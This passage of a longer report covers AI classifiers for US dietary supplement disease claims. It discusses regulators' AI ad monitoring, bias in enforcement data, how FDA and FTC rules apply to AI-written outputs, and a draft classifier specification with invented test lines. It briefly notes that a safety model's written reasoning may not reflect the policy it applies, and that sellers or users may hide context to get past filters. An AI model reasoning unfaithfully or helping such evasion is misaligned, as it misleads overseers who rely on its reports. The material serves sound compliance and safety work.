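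The ASA's later *Pulse Report* (2026) measured how well a model finds environmental claims in ads. The model's developers refined its instructions using 448 human-labeled ads, then tested it on a separate labeled set. Precision was 87% and recall was 63%. The model only had to detect environmental claims, not judge whether they complied with the code. This was an easier task than the one in the alcohol trial, so the higher precision does not show that the technology had improved by that much.

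The recall figures are more useful for supplements. The model found 93% of ads containing "plastic free" and 88% of those containing "biodegradable" but averaged 63%, so it must have done much worse on less explicit claims. The ASA gives "ethical" and "save money on energy bills" as examples of wording that consumers and experts may not consistently read as environmental. Some of the model's apparent misses may therefore be ads that the experts could have labelled either way. A supplement classifier will probably show the same pattern, with high recall for named diseases and much lower recall for implied ones.

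### The 309,000 wellness ads

In October 2026 the ASA published a study of health claims. Nicolle (2026), in *Thousands of supplement ads at risk of non-compliance, ASA investigation finds*, reported that the regulator had analyzed 309,000 relevant ads and identified seven topics of greatest concern. Mushroom supplements, research peptides, and products for colic and reflux in babies carried the highest risk. Jessica Tye, a manager at the ASA, said more than 86% of the ads in every category reviewed were rated a medium or high compliance risk.

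The figure is based on risk ratings, not findings that ads broke the code, and many ads rated medium risk could be acceptable. It also isn't comparable to the 20% that the Inspector General found on American labels. An ad for mushroom gummies can break the British code with a phrase as mild as "super mushroom", which would not be a disease claim on an American bottle. A very high rate of violations is believable under a rule that strict.

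Precision depends on how common violations are, so it would be wrong to discount the 86% by assuming that only four in ten flags are correct, as in the alcohol trial. In the example above, the model wrongly flagged 39 of 960 acceptable ads, or about 4%. If the same model, with 65% recall and a 4% false-alarm rate, checked 1,000 ads of which half broke the code, it would flag 325 of the 500 bad ads and 20 of the 500 good ones, so 94% of its flags would be correct. Precision would be higher only because violations were more common, so a builder who quotes one precision figure for every product category will mislead people about most of them.

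### Why enforcement records make biased training data

A classifier trained on enforcement records learns from the cases a regulator chose to pursue. *Misleading Health Ads* (Singh, 2026) reports an extreme example from India. In its latest review, the country's advertising watchdog completed 60 cases about ads for nutraceuticals (foods and supplements sold for their health benefits), and all 60 required changes. A model trained only on those cases could get every one right by labeling everything a violation.

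Regulators also choose which ads to monitor. The ASA's *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines* covers ads from "high priority advertisers". The ASA assessed about 900 of roughly 35,000 ads for weight management services as likely to break the rules. These were less than 3% of the ads, but they came from 38 of the 44 advertisers. A model that could see the advertiser's name might learn to associate nearly all of these companies with violations, although most of their ads were apparently fine. Neither proportion applies to companies that the ASA did not monitor.

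Labeling unchallenged claims as permitted would supply the missing examples, but many of the labels would be wrong. All 127 products in the Inspector General's sample were on sale, including 26 that carried disease claims. A builder who took being on sale as a sign of approval would have mislabeled those 26, and a model trained on those labels would tend to let such claims through. The mislabeled claims would tend to be implied ones, because the FDA is more likely to notice "cures cancer" than a subtle suggestion about joints. Implied claims are already the hardest for a classifier to find.

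Public records also leave out most of what regulators do. Advertisers amended or withdrew 33,903 ads in 2024 after the ASA intervened, and its monitoring system had identified 94% of them, according to Marketing Beat's *How the ASA used AI to monitor 28 million online ads*. The system was the source of only 41 published formal rulings. These rulings give the regulator's reasons, so they are much more useful than a record showing only that an ad disappeared, but they are a small and deliberate selection. An advertiser who changes an ad has not necessarily conceded that the ad broke the code.

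A published ruling on an ad may not apply to a single sentence taken out of it. The ASA judged "superstar mushroom" to be a health claim in the context of ads that made a range of other health claims. If a builder adds the phrase to a training set as a "violation" without the rest of the ad, the model may start to block recipes. FDA warning letters pose the same problem, because the agency interprets a phrase together with the rest of the labeling.

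The bias could also grow. The ASA gave its model examples from past rulings, which is a reasonable way to explain the code. But if experts then review mainly what the model flags, and their decisions become the next set of examples, the system will get better at finding familiar violations and may never find unfamiliar ones. In the alcohol trial, the ASA guarded against this by having people check a sample of ads the model had passed, which allowed it to estimate that a third of the problem ads were getting through.

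## Which AI outputs the rule covers

The supplement rule governs what sellers say about their products. Most discussion of herbs and health falls outside it, even when it sounds medical. The FDA wrote in the rule's 2000 preamble that the rule applies only to dietary supplements for human consumption and does not interpret the rest of food and drug law.

Whether the supplement rule covers a sentence can depend on who publishes it. The FDA counts depression as a disease, so "St. John's wort can relieve mild depression" is a disease claim on a bottle of the herb. In the warning letter *ProHealth Inc* (2021), the FDA objected to a seller's web page that called its extract "Effective for mild to moderate depression". The health-information page *Can St. John's wort products help relieve depression?* uses nearly the same wording, stating that some of these products "can relieve mild to moderate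 depression in the short term". That page sells nothing, so the supplement rule gives the FDA no reason to object to it.

A classifier given only the text can't distinguish these situations. If the same sentence appears 30 times in sellers' copy and 70 times elsewhere, the classifier must give all 100 instances the same label. Allowing them all minimizes errors but still mislabels the 30 in sellers' copy. A more capable model would make the same 30 errors, because the text doesn't show who is speaking or why.

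### One sentence in four uses

| Use | Speaker | Kind of text | How US law applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's copywriting tool | The seller, once it publishes the text | Labeling if it accompanies the product, otherwise advertising | Disease claim under FDA law; FTC law covers the advertising. Settled for the seller |
| Retailer's shopping assistant | The retailer, perhaps repeating a manufacturer | Probably labeling or advertising | The same laws, but unsettled unless the retailer owns the brand |
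| General assistant answering a question | The AI provider | Neither, if nobody is selling the herb | Outside the supplement rule. Fairly settled until the answer includes ads or purchase links |
| Summary of a published trial | Whoever publishes it | Neither on a research site; usually labeling or advertising in a seller's hands | Outside the rule on a research site. Unsettled for some AI-written texts used in selling |

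A draft from a copywriting tool isn't a claim to consumers until the seller publishes it. The seller is then responsible for it, just as if an employee had written it. The FDA told ProHealth that its claims made the extract an unapproved new drug. The agency also called the product misbranded, because people can't safely treat depression without supervision and so nobody could write adequate directions for them. The FDA didn't have to decide whether the web page was labeling or advertising, since either can be evidence of intended use. It is less clear whether the company behind a copywriting tool could share the seller's responsibility.

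Softer wording would not fix the sentence. The Tan Sheet's *St. John's wort as "alternative" treatment for "the blues" is drug claim* reports that the FDA objected when the supplement company Shaklee offered the herb as a natural alternative for people who "suffer from the blues", because the phrase implied depression. In another letter, the FDA cited "Traditionally used for depression" as evidence that a seller intended its herb as a drug. A copywriting tool would therefore be wrong to suggest either phrase as a safe rewrite.

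Even in this tool, the sentence is sometimes harmless. A compliance manager might ask for ten claims that sales staff must never make, and "St. John's wort can relieve mild depression" would be a suitable example.

The shopping assistant is harder to classify. In its letter *Blossom Nature, LLC* (2021), the FDA followed a link from a seller's website to its Amazon page and counted the claims on both, including a graphic with the words "the best treatment for depression, anxiety and stress". So a seller's claims on a retailer's site also count against the seller. But the FDA sent that letter to Blossom Nature, not to Amazon, and it concerned claims on the seller's own pages, whereas a shopping assistant may write a sentence that the manufacturer has never seen.

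Labeling includes written material that accompanies a product. The Supreme Court held in *Kordel v. United States* (1948) that leaflets can accompany a product even if the seller ships them separately. By that reasoning, an AI reply that recommends a supplement and explains what it does looks like labeling. The comparison is imperfect, because the seller in *Kordel* supplied the leaflets himself. A retailer that sells the herb under its own brand is in much the same position as ProHealth.

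If these replies were treated as labeling, a reply that the herb "supports mood" would be a structure/function claim, so it would need the disclaimer and a notice to the FDA within 30 days. That procedure suits a label that stays the same for months, but an assistant might word the claim differently for every customer.

FTC law applies more easily to the shopping assistant because the FTC does not use DSHEA's categories. The retailer would still need good evidence that the herb relieves mild depression.

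A general assistant that answers "Does St. John's wort help with depression?" is not selling the herb. Its provider's position is roughly that of the National Center for Complementary and Integrative Health (NCCIH), a research center in the same federal department as the FDA. NCCIH's *St. John's Wort and Depression* discusses the herb as a treatment at length and concludes that it "isn't consistently effective". It also warns that the herb can weaken birth control pills, warfarin and some HIV drugs, and that combining it with certain antidepressants can be life-threatening. An assistant that omits these warnings gives a poor and possibly dangerous answer, and other laws might apply if someone is hurt, but it has not made a supplement disease claim.

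The same answer begins to look like advertising if the provider earns money from it, for example by linking to a particular supplement and taking a commission on the sale. The classifier would need information about both the link and the payment, and the payment may not appear in the output.

### Literature that helps to sell a supplement

Whether the rule covers the fourth use, a summary of a trial, depends on what someone does with the summary. On a research institute's website, it is neither labeling nor advertising for a supplement. A seller who puts it beside a bottle is using it to sell the product, though Congress has exempted some literature used that way.

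Under the U.S. Code's *Dietary supplement labeling exemptions*, a provision that DSHEA added at 21 U.S.C. 343-2, a publication used in selling a supplement is not labeling if the seller reprints it "in its entirety" and meets five conditions:

- The publication is not false or misleading.
- It does not promote a particular manufacturer or brand.
- The seller presents it, alone or with other items on the subject, so as to give a balanced view of the available science.
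- In a shop, the seller keeps it physically separate from the supplements.
- The seller attaches no other information to it, by sticker or any other method.

A shop that meets these conditions can hand out a complete journal article concluding that St. John's wort relieves mild depression, but it could not print the same conclusion on the bottle. The government must prove any allegation that the article is false or misleading. Congress did not specify who must prove the other conditions.

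An AI-written summary of a trial would probably not qualify for the exemption, regardless of the five conditions. The exemption covers articles, book chapters and official abstracts "prepared by the author or the editors". A seller's summary of someone else's article is neither the official abstract nor a reprint of the whole article. A summary written by the seller's staff would be ineligible for the same reason.

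Two other cases are less clear. If researchers use a language model to draft the abstract of their own paper, and the journal prints the draft they adopt, they have arguably still "prepared" it. A company might also publish an AI-written review of the research and then reprint the whole review. The statute's list of publications begins with "including", so other kinds may qualify, and none of the five conditions expressly requires an independent author. But a court could still decide that sales literature does not become a "publication" just because the seller publishes it first.

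Balance would also be difficult to achieve. According to NCCIH, a 2008 review of 29 studies suggested that the herb may work better than a placebo for mild to moderate major depression. But the herb showed no advantage over placebo in a 2002 trial of 340 participants with moderately severe major depression or in a 2011 trial of 73 participants with minor depression. A seller who displayed only a summary of the 2008 review would give a one-sided account.

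Summarizing even one trial fairly takes care. The National Institute of Mental Health's *For Minor Depression, Study Shows No Benefit Over Placebo* reports that researchers did not blame the small size of their 2011 trial for St. John's wort failing to beat placebo. They said people taking the placebo had improved substantially. But with 73 people divided among three treatments, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It would therefore overstate the finding to write "St. John's wort does not work" and misreport it to write "St. John's wort can relieve mild depression."

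The conditions were also written for printed material. It isn't obvious what physical separation means in a chat window, and a purchase button under an article might count as attached information.

A publication that meets every condition of the exemption is not treated as labeling, but the FDA may still infer from other evidence that the seller intends the product as a drug. The exemption's wording allows this, and Emord & Associates, a law firm that argues the industry's side, complains that the agency has made the exemption "useless to the industry". The exemption also does not bind the FTC, which, according to a summary on JD Supra, decides case by case whether a reference to third-party literature implies a deceptive claim.

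### Systems that write product claims

Companies already use language models to write claims. *Accelerate Creation of Product Claims Using Generative AI* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Claim Advisor, a tool built by researchers at the University of Cincinnati and the consumer goods company P&G. It searches a company's old claims, writes new ones and predicts which claims consumers will prefer.

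The researchers tested the writing function in three rounds of 30 claims each. In each round, consumers repeatedly picked the best and worst claims from small sets. People had written the first 30 claims, and 20% of those claims scored as highly appealing. Claim Advisor wrote the next 30 using earlier results, and 33% reached that level. It then used those results to write a third set, and all 30 claims scored as highly appealing.

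Two limitations weaken the last figure. The researchers did not give human writers the same feedback and a chance to try again, so part of the improvement may come from the feedback rather than the model. They also based the cutoff for "highly appealing" on the company's own past studies.

More important for the supplement rule, the test measured the claims' appeal, not their legality. Liang and colleagues want the tool's claims to be compliant as well as persuasive, but they still require technical tests and legal review before a new claim goes on a product. For supplements, optimizing for appeal could make that review harder. A shopper with low mood may well prefer "relieves mild depression" to "supports mood", and a tool that learns from shoppers' choices would then move toward the prohibited wording.

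Claim Advisor can also retrieve claims that lawyers have already approved, and the researchers say a company can reuse these directly on a similar product or in another sales channel. Reuse is riskier for supplements because a name such as "Soothing Sleep" could become a disease claim on a web page that omits the label's limit to occasional sleeplessness. The approval needs to stay attached to the product and the surrounding text.

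### When the seller is hard to see

The copywriting tool has an identifiable customer, but sellers who use AI-made wellness influencers can easily conceal their role. The Star's *An Amish avatar and an AI monk are pitching supplements* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes Melanskia, an AI-generated Amish woman with more than 300,000 Instagram followers. She recommends a drink mix for removing "industrial waste" from the liver. The brand's owner, Josemaria Silvestrini, relies on more than three dozen independent creators to make the videos and promote the product through what look like personal accounts. He also advertises an effect on microplastics in the body, which he has not yet tested.

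In July, another New York Times investigation found avatars posing as doctors, with invented credentials and offices. One ad claimed that a herbal supplement treated kidney disease better than medication. *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026) reports the trade association's reply that such ads are "clear violations of the law" and that AI had only made an old tactic easier. The Council is right that the kidney claim would be unlawful whoever made it, but a regulator would still have to work out which company to pursue when an anonymous business sells the product and someone else makes the video.

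404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* reports that in February Humann, which sells beet supplements, sued Ambrosia Brands, the company behind the competing brand Rosabella. Humann alleges that Ambrosia coached creators through a private Discord channel to make hundreds of misleading TikTok videos, many with AI-generated doctors, and that the creators earned commissions on sales. Ambrosia responds that Humann has alleged no facts that plausibly show Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what the creators did.

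One of those creators, Harry Chang, explained his method on YouTube. He copied a script from another account, changed it to suggest that people in Asia or Africa had long used the remedy, and gave it to a voice generator. The generator received only the words of the script, which did not show whether Chang would earn a commission or whether Ambrosia had asked for the script.

Whether a statement is true can depend on who says it. "This tea settled my stomach" could be an honest report from a customer, but it would be false from the avatar Melanskia. A vice president of the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulator, observed in MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". A New York law due to take effect in June 2026 requires advertisers to disclose synthetic performers.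 Disclosure would tell viewers that Melanskia isn't real, but it would not make a disease claim permissible.

The supplement rule covers bad health advice only if someone is using it to sell a supplement. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) identified 232 Facebook accounts, with more than 81 million followers in total, that publish AI-made health content, some of it to promote supplements and guides. One message was that "fruit can starve cancer". That claim is false and dangerous, but the rule doesn't cover it on its own.

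### The same distinction in wellness software

The FDA also separates wellness from disease when it decides which software and gadgets to regulate as medical devices. Under a law passed in 2016, software is not a device if its maker intends it for "maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" and it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease or condition. *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the FDA revised on January 6, explains how the agency interprets that exclusion and states that it does not intend to enforce device requirements against other low-risk wellness products. The guidance expressly excludes dietary supplements.

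The guidance allows two kinds of claims. The first kind, such as "promote relaxation", mentions no disease. The second may name a chronic disease if experts generally accept that a healthy lifestyle affects it and the claim says only that the lifestyle "may help to reduce the risk of" the disease or "may help living well with" it.

Some results therefore differ greatly from those for supplements. An app that tracks sleep, work and exercise may claim that these habits, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". The FDA cited "Reduces anxiety" against ProHealth as evidence of a drug claim, so a supplement seller who put the app's phrase on a bottle would risk an objection. A classifier trained on supplement decisions would probably block the app's claim, and one trained on wellness software might allow the same phrase on a bottle.

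The 2026 revision also lets wearables estimate measures such as blood pressure and blood glucose for wellness purposes, if the sensor does not pierce the skin and the maker has validated any values that resemble clinical ones. Honigman's *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* says the change affects wearables most and connects it to the FDA's recent dispute with WHOOP, a wrist-strap maker. A device may suggest that a user see a health professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

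Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) warns that the revision introduces "a few ambiguities". One is visible in the guidance itself, where the FDA allows wellness claims that name migraine or type 2 diabetes but says a few paragraphs later that products are not general wellness products if their labeling refers to "specific diseases". The second passage follows the discussion of sensors, so the agency may have meant it to apply only to them. A policy-prompted classifier given the whole guidance would have no clear basis for choosing between the two readings.

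Here too, the classifier needs the product type as well as the wording of the claim. "Improves memory" is an acceptable kind of claim for a puzzle game, but the guidance does not cover a device that is sold with the same claim and stimulates the brain electrically, because the electricity could hurt someone.

### When the text might be enough

Sellers often identify themselves in what they write. Blossom Nature's website claimed that one of its 450 mg capsules, taken twice a day, relieves symptoms of depression. Any competent classifier could recognize that as sales copy. Guessing the speaker from the style is likely to fail with ProHealth's six-word claim, or with an influencer paid to sound like an ordinary consumer. A seller who wants to avoid a filter also has a reason to remove identifying clues.

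A classifier can also work without information about the speaker if the speaker never changes. Suppose a company runs its classifier only on finished label copy for its own supplements. Every output has the same speaker and purpose, so the builder can write the rule for that setting and have the classifier read only the text. Because the rule assumes that speaker and purpose, the classifier will mislabel outputs if someone later moves it to a general assistant.

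In other settings, the system has to give the classifier some facts about the deployment, such as whether the operator sells the product. A later specification can define which facts to pass and what to assume when they are missing. Some of these facts will be unreliable. For example, a user can tell a general assistant that a paragraph is for a biology essay and then use it on a supplement label. The provider can't prevent that by reading the paragraph more closely, and the seller who publishes it remains responsible for the claim.

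### Choosing a stricter policy

A provider could avoid most of this by blocking the sentence for everyone. The law generally lets a company restrict its assistant more than the law requires. A uniform policy is also cheaper to run, doesn't depend on users telling the truth, and gives less help to sellers who don't identify themselves. The sentence is also a poor summary of the evidence, which gives a company a reason to restrict it apart from DSHEA.

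A policy that blocks any output connecting a supplement with treating a disease would mainly hurt people asking ordinary questions. It would block much of NCCIH's page, including its account of the trials that found no benefit. A crude version could also block the warning about combining the herb with antidepressants, which people with depression particularly need. A narrower company policy might allow the claim only alongside the mixed evidence and the drug interactions. That seems better for a general assistant, though a seller could not make the claim lawful on a bottle by adding the same information.

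Whichever policy the company chooses, it should record the legal category and its own decision separately. For the general assistant's answer, the legal label might be "outside the supplement rule" and the policy label "rewrite with evidence and interactions". If reviewers record both as "disease claim", their labels will misstate the law to anyone who later uses them to train a seller's compliance tool. The company also won't be able to tell whether the law required it to block an answer or it chose to, which matters when someone asks it to relax the policy.

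A stricter policy on disease claims does not ensure legal compliance. A seller's tool that never mentions depression can still generate the claim "supports mood" for a product with no evidence behind it, leave out the disclaimer, or attribute the claim to an invented doctor.

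## Writing the rule as a classifier specification

The specification below is for a seller's copywriting tool, which is the simplest setting for a supplement classifier because everything the tool writes for publication has the same speaker and purpose. The tests in the specification come from the FDA's criteria. Where the agency's documents conflict, the specification follows the stricter one, though a company's lawyers might reasonably change that.

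### What the classifier judges

The classifier covers any text about a US dietary supplement that the seller may publish. In an advisory letter, the FDA told the seller GLPro to review its websites, labels, catalogs, videos and social media accounts and remove anything that implied a use against disease. This included customer testimonials and metatags, the hidden page descriptions that search engines read. A copywriting tool can produce most of these, so the classifier has to check them. A list of forbidden claims for training sales staff is outside the scope because no customer will read it.

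The builder must also choose how much text the classifier labels at once. Checking one sentence at a time is fast, but it misses meanings that arise from several sentences together. Suppose a web page opens with "High blood pressure runs in my family" and includes "beetroot supports healthy circulation" two paragraphs later. Neither sentence alone claims that beetroot affects a disease, but a customer who reads both will probably conclude that it is for high blood pressure. The classifier should therefore label the whole page and quote the passage that led to the label, so the tool can rewrite only that passage.

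A seller's conversation with the tool can be evidence of the seller's intent, just as an internal sales memo can, even though customers never see it. If a seller asks for "copy that diabetics will understand without us saying it", a person should review the request even when the resulting page is harmless.

### The first draft

The course notes *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* recommend four parts for a specification that a language model will read: an instruction, definitions, criteria and examples. They compare such a specification to labeling guidelines for expert annotators. A copywriting tool's specification also needs defaults for missing information and a list of actions.

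| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | Text about a US dietary supplement that the seller may publish |
| Unit | The whole page, with product name, testimonials, image descriptions and metatags |
| Disease | Damage that stops part of the body working properly, or a state that leads to it. Include mental illness, migraine and obesity. Exclude nutrient deficiencies, which have their own disclosure rule |
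| First check | Set aside any health claim that the FDA has authorized or tolerates, if the page meets its conditions. Judge the rest |
| Label | "Disease claim" if the page matches any test below and no exception to that test applies. Otherwise "permitted" |
| Missing context | Treat joint pain as a disease symptom. Treat heartburn and trouble sleeping the same way unless the page limits them to occasional problems. Treat stress and absentmindedness as ordinary unless the page links them to a disease. Send other unclear symptoms to a person |
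| Missing evidence | Keep the label, but send the page to a person if the seller has no studies on file for the claim |
| Actions | Permitted: allow with the disclaimer. Disease claim: rewrite if the seller has evidence for a permitted claim about the same function, otherwise block. Match on overall impression alone: send to a person |
| Output | Label, deciding test, quoted passage, action |

The tests follow, each with a pair of examples that are the FDA's own or close paraphrases.

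| Test | The page matches if it | Disease claim | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named disease | Suggests that the product affects a disease or group of diseases | "Reduces the pain and stiffness associated with arthritis" | "Better dietary and exercise patterns can contribute to disease prevention" |
| Medicine | Mentions a treatment for a disease, or a class of such treatments. Exception: replacing a nutrient that a drug depletes | "A natural analgesic" | "Replaces a nutrient your medicine depletes" |
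| Symptom | Suggests a change in a characteristic symptom or measurement of a disease. Exceptions: occasional problems, levels already normal | "Reduces cholesterol" | "Maintains cholesterol levels that are already in the normal range" |
| Life stage | Suggests an effect on a condition of aging, menopause or the menstrual cycle that is uncommon or harmful | "For severe depression before your period" | "For mild mood changes before your period" |
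| Defense | Suggests support for a function whose only role is fighting disease | "Supports the body's ability to resist infection" | "Supports the immune system" |
| Overall impression | Suggests an effect on disease in some other way | A heart symbol | A picture of a healthy organ |

A page makes a disease claim if it matches at least one test and no exception to that test applies. An exception cancels only its own test. For example, "Eases occasional arthritis pain" might escape the symptom test because of the word "occasional", but it still matches the named-disease test.

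The order of the tests therefore doesn't affect the label. It only determines which test the classifier reports when a page matches several, so the tests a person can verify most quickly come first. The check for authorized health claims, however, has to come before all the tests, because an authorized claim usually names a disease and would otherwise match a test.

If the classifier reports which test decided its verdict, a reviewer can check one line of the specification instead of all of it. *LPG* (2026) describes a moderation model that similarly outputs a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy *n*", where *n* is the number of the broken rule. These reports can also reveal rules that never decide a case. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave language models 177 rules from the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network, and asked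 them to cite the rules behind their decisions on one set of posts. One model never cited half of the rules.

### Ten new outputs

The outputs below are invented. The actions assume that the seller has evidence for whatever bodily function each line mentions.

| Output | Deciding test | Draft label | Draft action |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Nature's Ozempic" | Medicine | Disease claim | Block |
| "Take it alongside your statin" | Medicine | Disease claim | Block |
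| "Keeps blood sugar steady after meals" | Symptom | Disease claim | Rewrite |
| "For knees that ache on the stairs" | Symptom | Disease claim | Rewrite |
| "Your zinc for when the whole office is sneezing" | Defense | Disease claim | Rewrite |
| "Eases the bloating before your period" | None (common and mild) | Permitted | Allow |
| "For the odd sleepless night before a big meeting" | None (occasional) | Permitted | Allow |
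| "Ask your doctor before use if you take warfarin" | Medicine | **Disease claim (wrong)** | Block |
| "Supports your body's natural GLP-1 response" | None | **Permitted (wrong)** | Allow |
| "Prescription-strength magnesium" | None | Permitted | **Allow (wrong)** |

Calling a supplement "nature's Ozempic" implies that it treats type 2 diabetes, as Ozempic does, though a seller might defend the phrase as a remark about weight loss, which supplements may mention. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) reports that the FDA regards "work like Ozempic" as an implied disease or drug claim.

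The draft labels "Take it alongside your statin" a disease claim, even though the line could just be advice about when to take a capsule. The FDA holds that naming a drug generally connects a supplement with that drug's purpose. A statin lowers cholesterol, and the line gives the customer no other reason to associate the supplement with the drug.

The blood sugar line is the most debatable. Blood sugar rises after meals in healthy people, so a reviewer could say that the line already describes normal function. The FDA accepted a similar claim in 2000 without a reference to normal levels, but the draft follows the FDA's later, stricter guide. The tool could instead write "helps maintain blood sugar levels that are already in the normal range." This wording doesn't mention meals, so a trial that measured blood sugar only after meals may not support it.

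Every rewrite needs to go through the classifier again. The tool might replace the line about sneezing with "zinc supports the immune system", which is permitted on its own. If the page still has a photograph of an office full of people with tissues, the defense test should match again.

### Revising the draft

The warfarin line is a safety warning. It matches the medicine test only because the draft copies the FDA's general remark about mentioning drugs and applies it to every mention. Blocking it would be a serious error, since some supplements interact dangerously with warfarin, a blood thinner. The revised test has a second exception:

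> A warning not to combine the product with a drug, or advice to ask a doctor first, is not a match unless it also suggests a benefit.

The last clause is necessary because a seller could phrase a claim as a warning. "Ask your doctor about lowering your statin dose once you start" sounds careful, but it implies that the supplement does what the statin does. The specification should include the warfarin line and the statin line together.

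"Supports your body's natural GLP-1 response" passes the draft because it mentions only a hormone. As with the British ad for Ovira, though, many customers will probably think of the weight-loss drugs. According to Katten, the FDA objects to claims that a product will "activate" or "support" this response, as well as to comparisons with Ozempic. That is a law firm's summary, not a ruling, but the agency is clearly watching such products. FDA's *MGX Essentials Co* (2026), an advisory letter dated March 31, addresses a company's claims for an oral liquid called "GLP-1 Pro".

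The obvious repair is to extend the medicine test to any substance that customers know mainly from a drug. That would be too broad. Many people know insulin mainly as a drug, so the test could match an ordinary sentence about how the body handles sugar. A short list with a date is safer:

> Also match these terms, which customers associate with drugs for a disease: GLP-1 (added December 2026).

The current actions don't handle "prescription-strength magnesium" correctly. The FDA does not automatically treat "Rx" or "prescription" as a disease claim, because some prescription drugs are for conditions that are not diseases. But it does consider the words misleading when they imply that a supplement is a prescription drug, and a misleading product label is also unlawful. So "permitted" is the correct disease label for this line, but the tool shouldn't publish it. Adding "prescription" to one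 of the disease tests would block the line but wrongly label it a disease claim. It would be better to add a separate flag, "may mislead about what the product is", that blocks the page regardless of its disease label.

A revision can cause errors on outputs that were previously classified correctly, so the builder should run all ten outputs again after each change. For instance, the exception for warnings must not exempt the line about taking the product alongside a statin.

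### Training on labeled examples

The builder now has to turn the specification into a working program. Traditionally, people label thousands of pages and the builder trains a classifier on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the written rules.

Once trained, the classifier is fast and cheap to run, but the training examples are hard to get. Enforcement records are a biased source, so the seller would have to pay qualified reviewers to label new pages, including many with implied claims.

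Changing the rules is also slow. To add the GLP-1 entry, the builder would have to find the relevant pages in the training set, relabel them and train the classifier again. A classifier trained for one policy may do badly under another. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) reports that training on a very permissive or very restrictive policy significantly reduced performance under other policies. Those tests used images, but a company that sells supplements in both the United States and Britain should expect similar trouble.

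*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes CaseLaw, a system that finds decided cases similar to the new content and labels the content by a vote among those cases. Changing the policy requires only editing the library of cases, with no retraining. This approach suits a rule that the FDA explains largely through examples, but it suits the exceptions less well because "ask your doctor before use" and "ask your doctor about lowering your dose" are very similar but need opposite labels.

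### Generating the examples from the rules

A builder without labeled pages can have a language model write them. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for a small safety classifier from the AI company Mistral.

They began with a list of 73 narrow categories of harmful content, grouped into broader ones. For each category, a language model received a harmless text, the target category and a similar "sibling" category. It rewrote the text to violate the target but not the sibling, and wrote a yes/no question about each category. The classifier then trained on the rewritten text twice, with "yes" as the answer to the target's question and "no" as the answer to the sibling's, so it had to learn which rule the text broke rather than just detect that the text was harmful.

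For supplements, the model might receive "Magnesium is found in nuts and leafy greens" and an instruction to suggest relief from a chronic symptom without naming a disease. It could produce "Magnesium for legs that never stop aching." The answer would be yes to "Does this suggest relief from a disease symptom?" and no to "Does this name a disease?"

Training on public safety data alone gave the classifier an F1 score of 61.1% on categories it had not trained on. (F1 combines precision and recall and is high only when both are.) Adding the generated examples raised F1 to 84.4%. Recall rose from 46.0% to 95.0%, while precision fell from 90.8% to 75.9%, so the classifier missed far fewer violations but raised more false alarms. Calvi and colleagues then blended several versions of the model, which raised precision to 92.0% but lowered recall somewhat.

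The weakness of this method is that the generating model's interpretation of the rule determines the reference labels. If that model classifies "supports the immune system" as a disease claim, it will write thousands of examples that teach the same mistake. Having a second model check the examples, as Calvi and colleagues did for their test data, removes occasional errors but not a misinterpretation that both models share. A qualified person should read a sample from every test and exception before training starts.

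### Giving the model the rules

A policy-prompted classifier needs no training examples from the builder. In October 2025, OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone may download and modify. Each takes the specification (which OpenAI calls a policy) and the content to classify, works through the policy in writing, and then gives its conclusion. According to OpenAI's download page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, users can set how much the model reasons, and the larger model fits on a single high-end graphics processor.

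The models follow the approach of an internal OpenAI tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool on labeling tasks and rewarded it when its judgments matched those of human experts. The aim was to teach the model to apply written rules in general, so that a builder can give it rules it has never seen.

The written reasoning helps with drafting. If the model blocked the warfarin warning and explained that the page "mentions a treatment for a disease", the writer would know which words to change. But the reasoning is not a dependable record of why the model made its decision. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was asked to apply.

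The same report gives the larger model a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3%. For this test, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and asked for a label under each. An input counted as correct only if every label matched the reference labels, so a model that got three policies right and a fourth wrong received no credit for that input.

A model can be fairly accurate on each policy and still score low on such a test. If it were right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, it would get all seven right on about 48% of inputs (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). OpenAI doesn't report the number of policies or the accuracy on each, so readers can't calculate the model's accuracy on a single specification from the 46.3% score.

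The figure is more useful for comparing models. On the same test, gpt-oss-120b without the extra training scored 32.5%, OpenAI's much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. Training a model to apply policies evidently helped, at least on OpenAI's own policies and labels.

OpenAI also states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labeled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that training one may be preferable for more complex risks. It adds that the gpt-oss-safeguard models take a lot of time and computation to run. OpenAI's own systems often use a small, fast classifier to find content on a sensitive subject and then have Safety Reasoner examine only that content. A supplement copywriting tool would gain less from this arrangement, because all of its output is about the sensitive subject.

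### Results from 2026

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) supports OpenAI's statement about trained classifiers. The researchers' company, Reflection, trained a classifier on about 60,000 labeled records and another 107,000 that a larger model had scored. They then compared it with other models, most of which received the same 14-category safety policy in the prompt. The results below are for AI assistants' answers, which are closer to marketing copy than users' requests are.

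| Model | How it gets the rules | F1 | Harmful answers caught with at most 5% of safe ones flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | Training on labeled records | 89.0% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Policy in the prompt | 81.3% | 48.3% |
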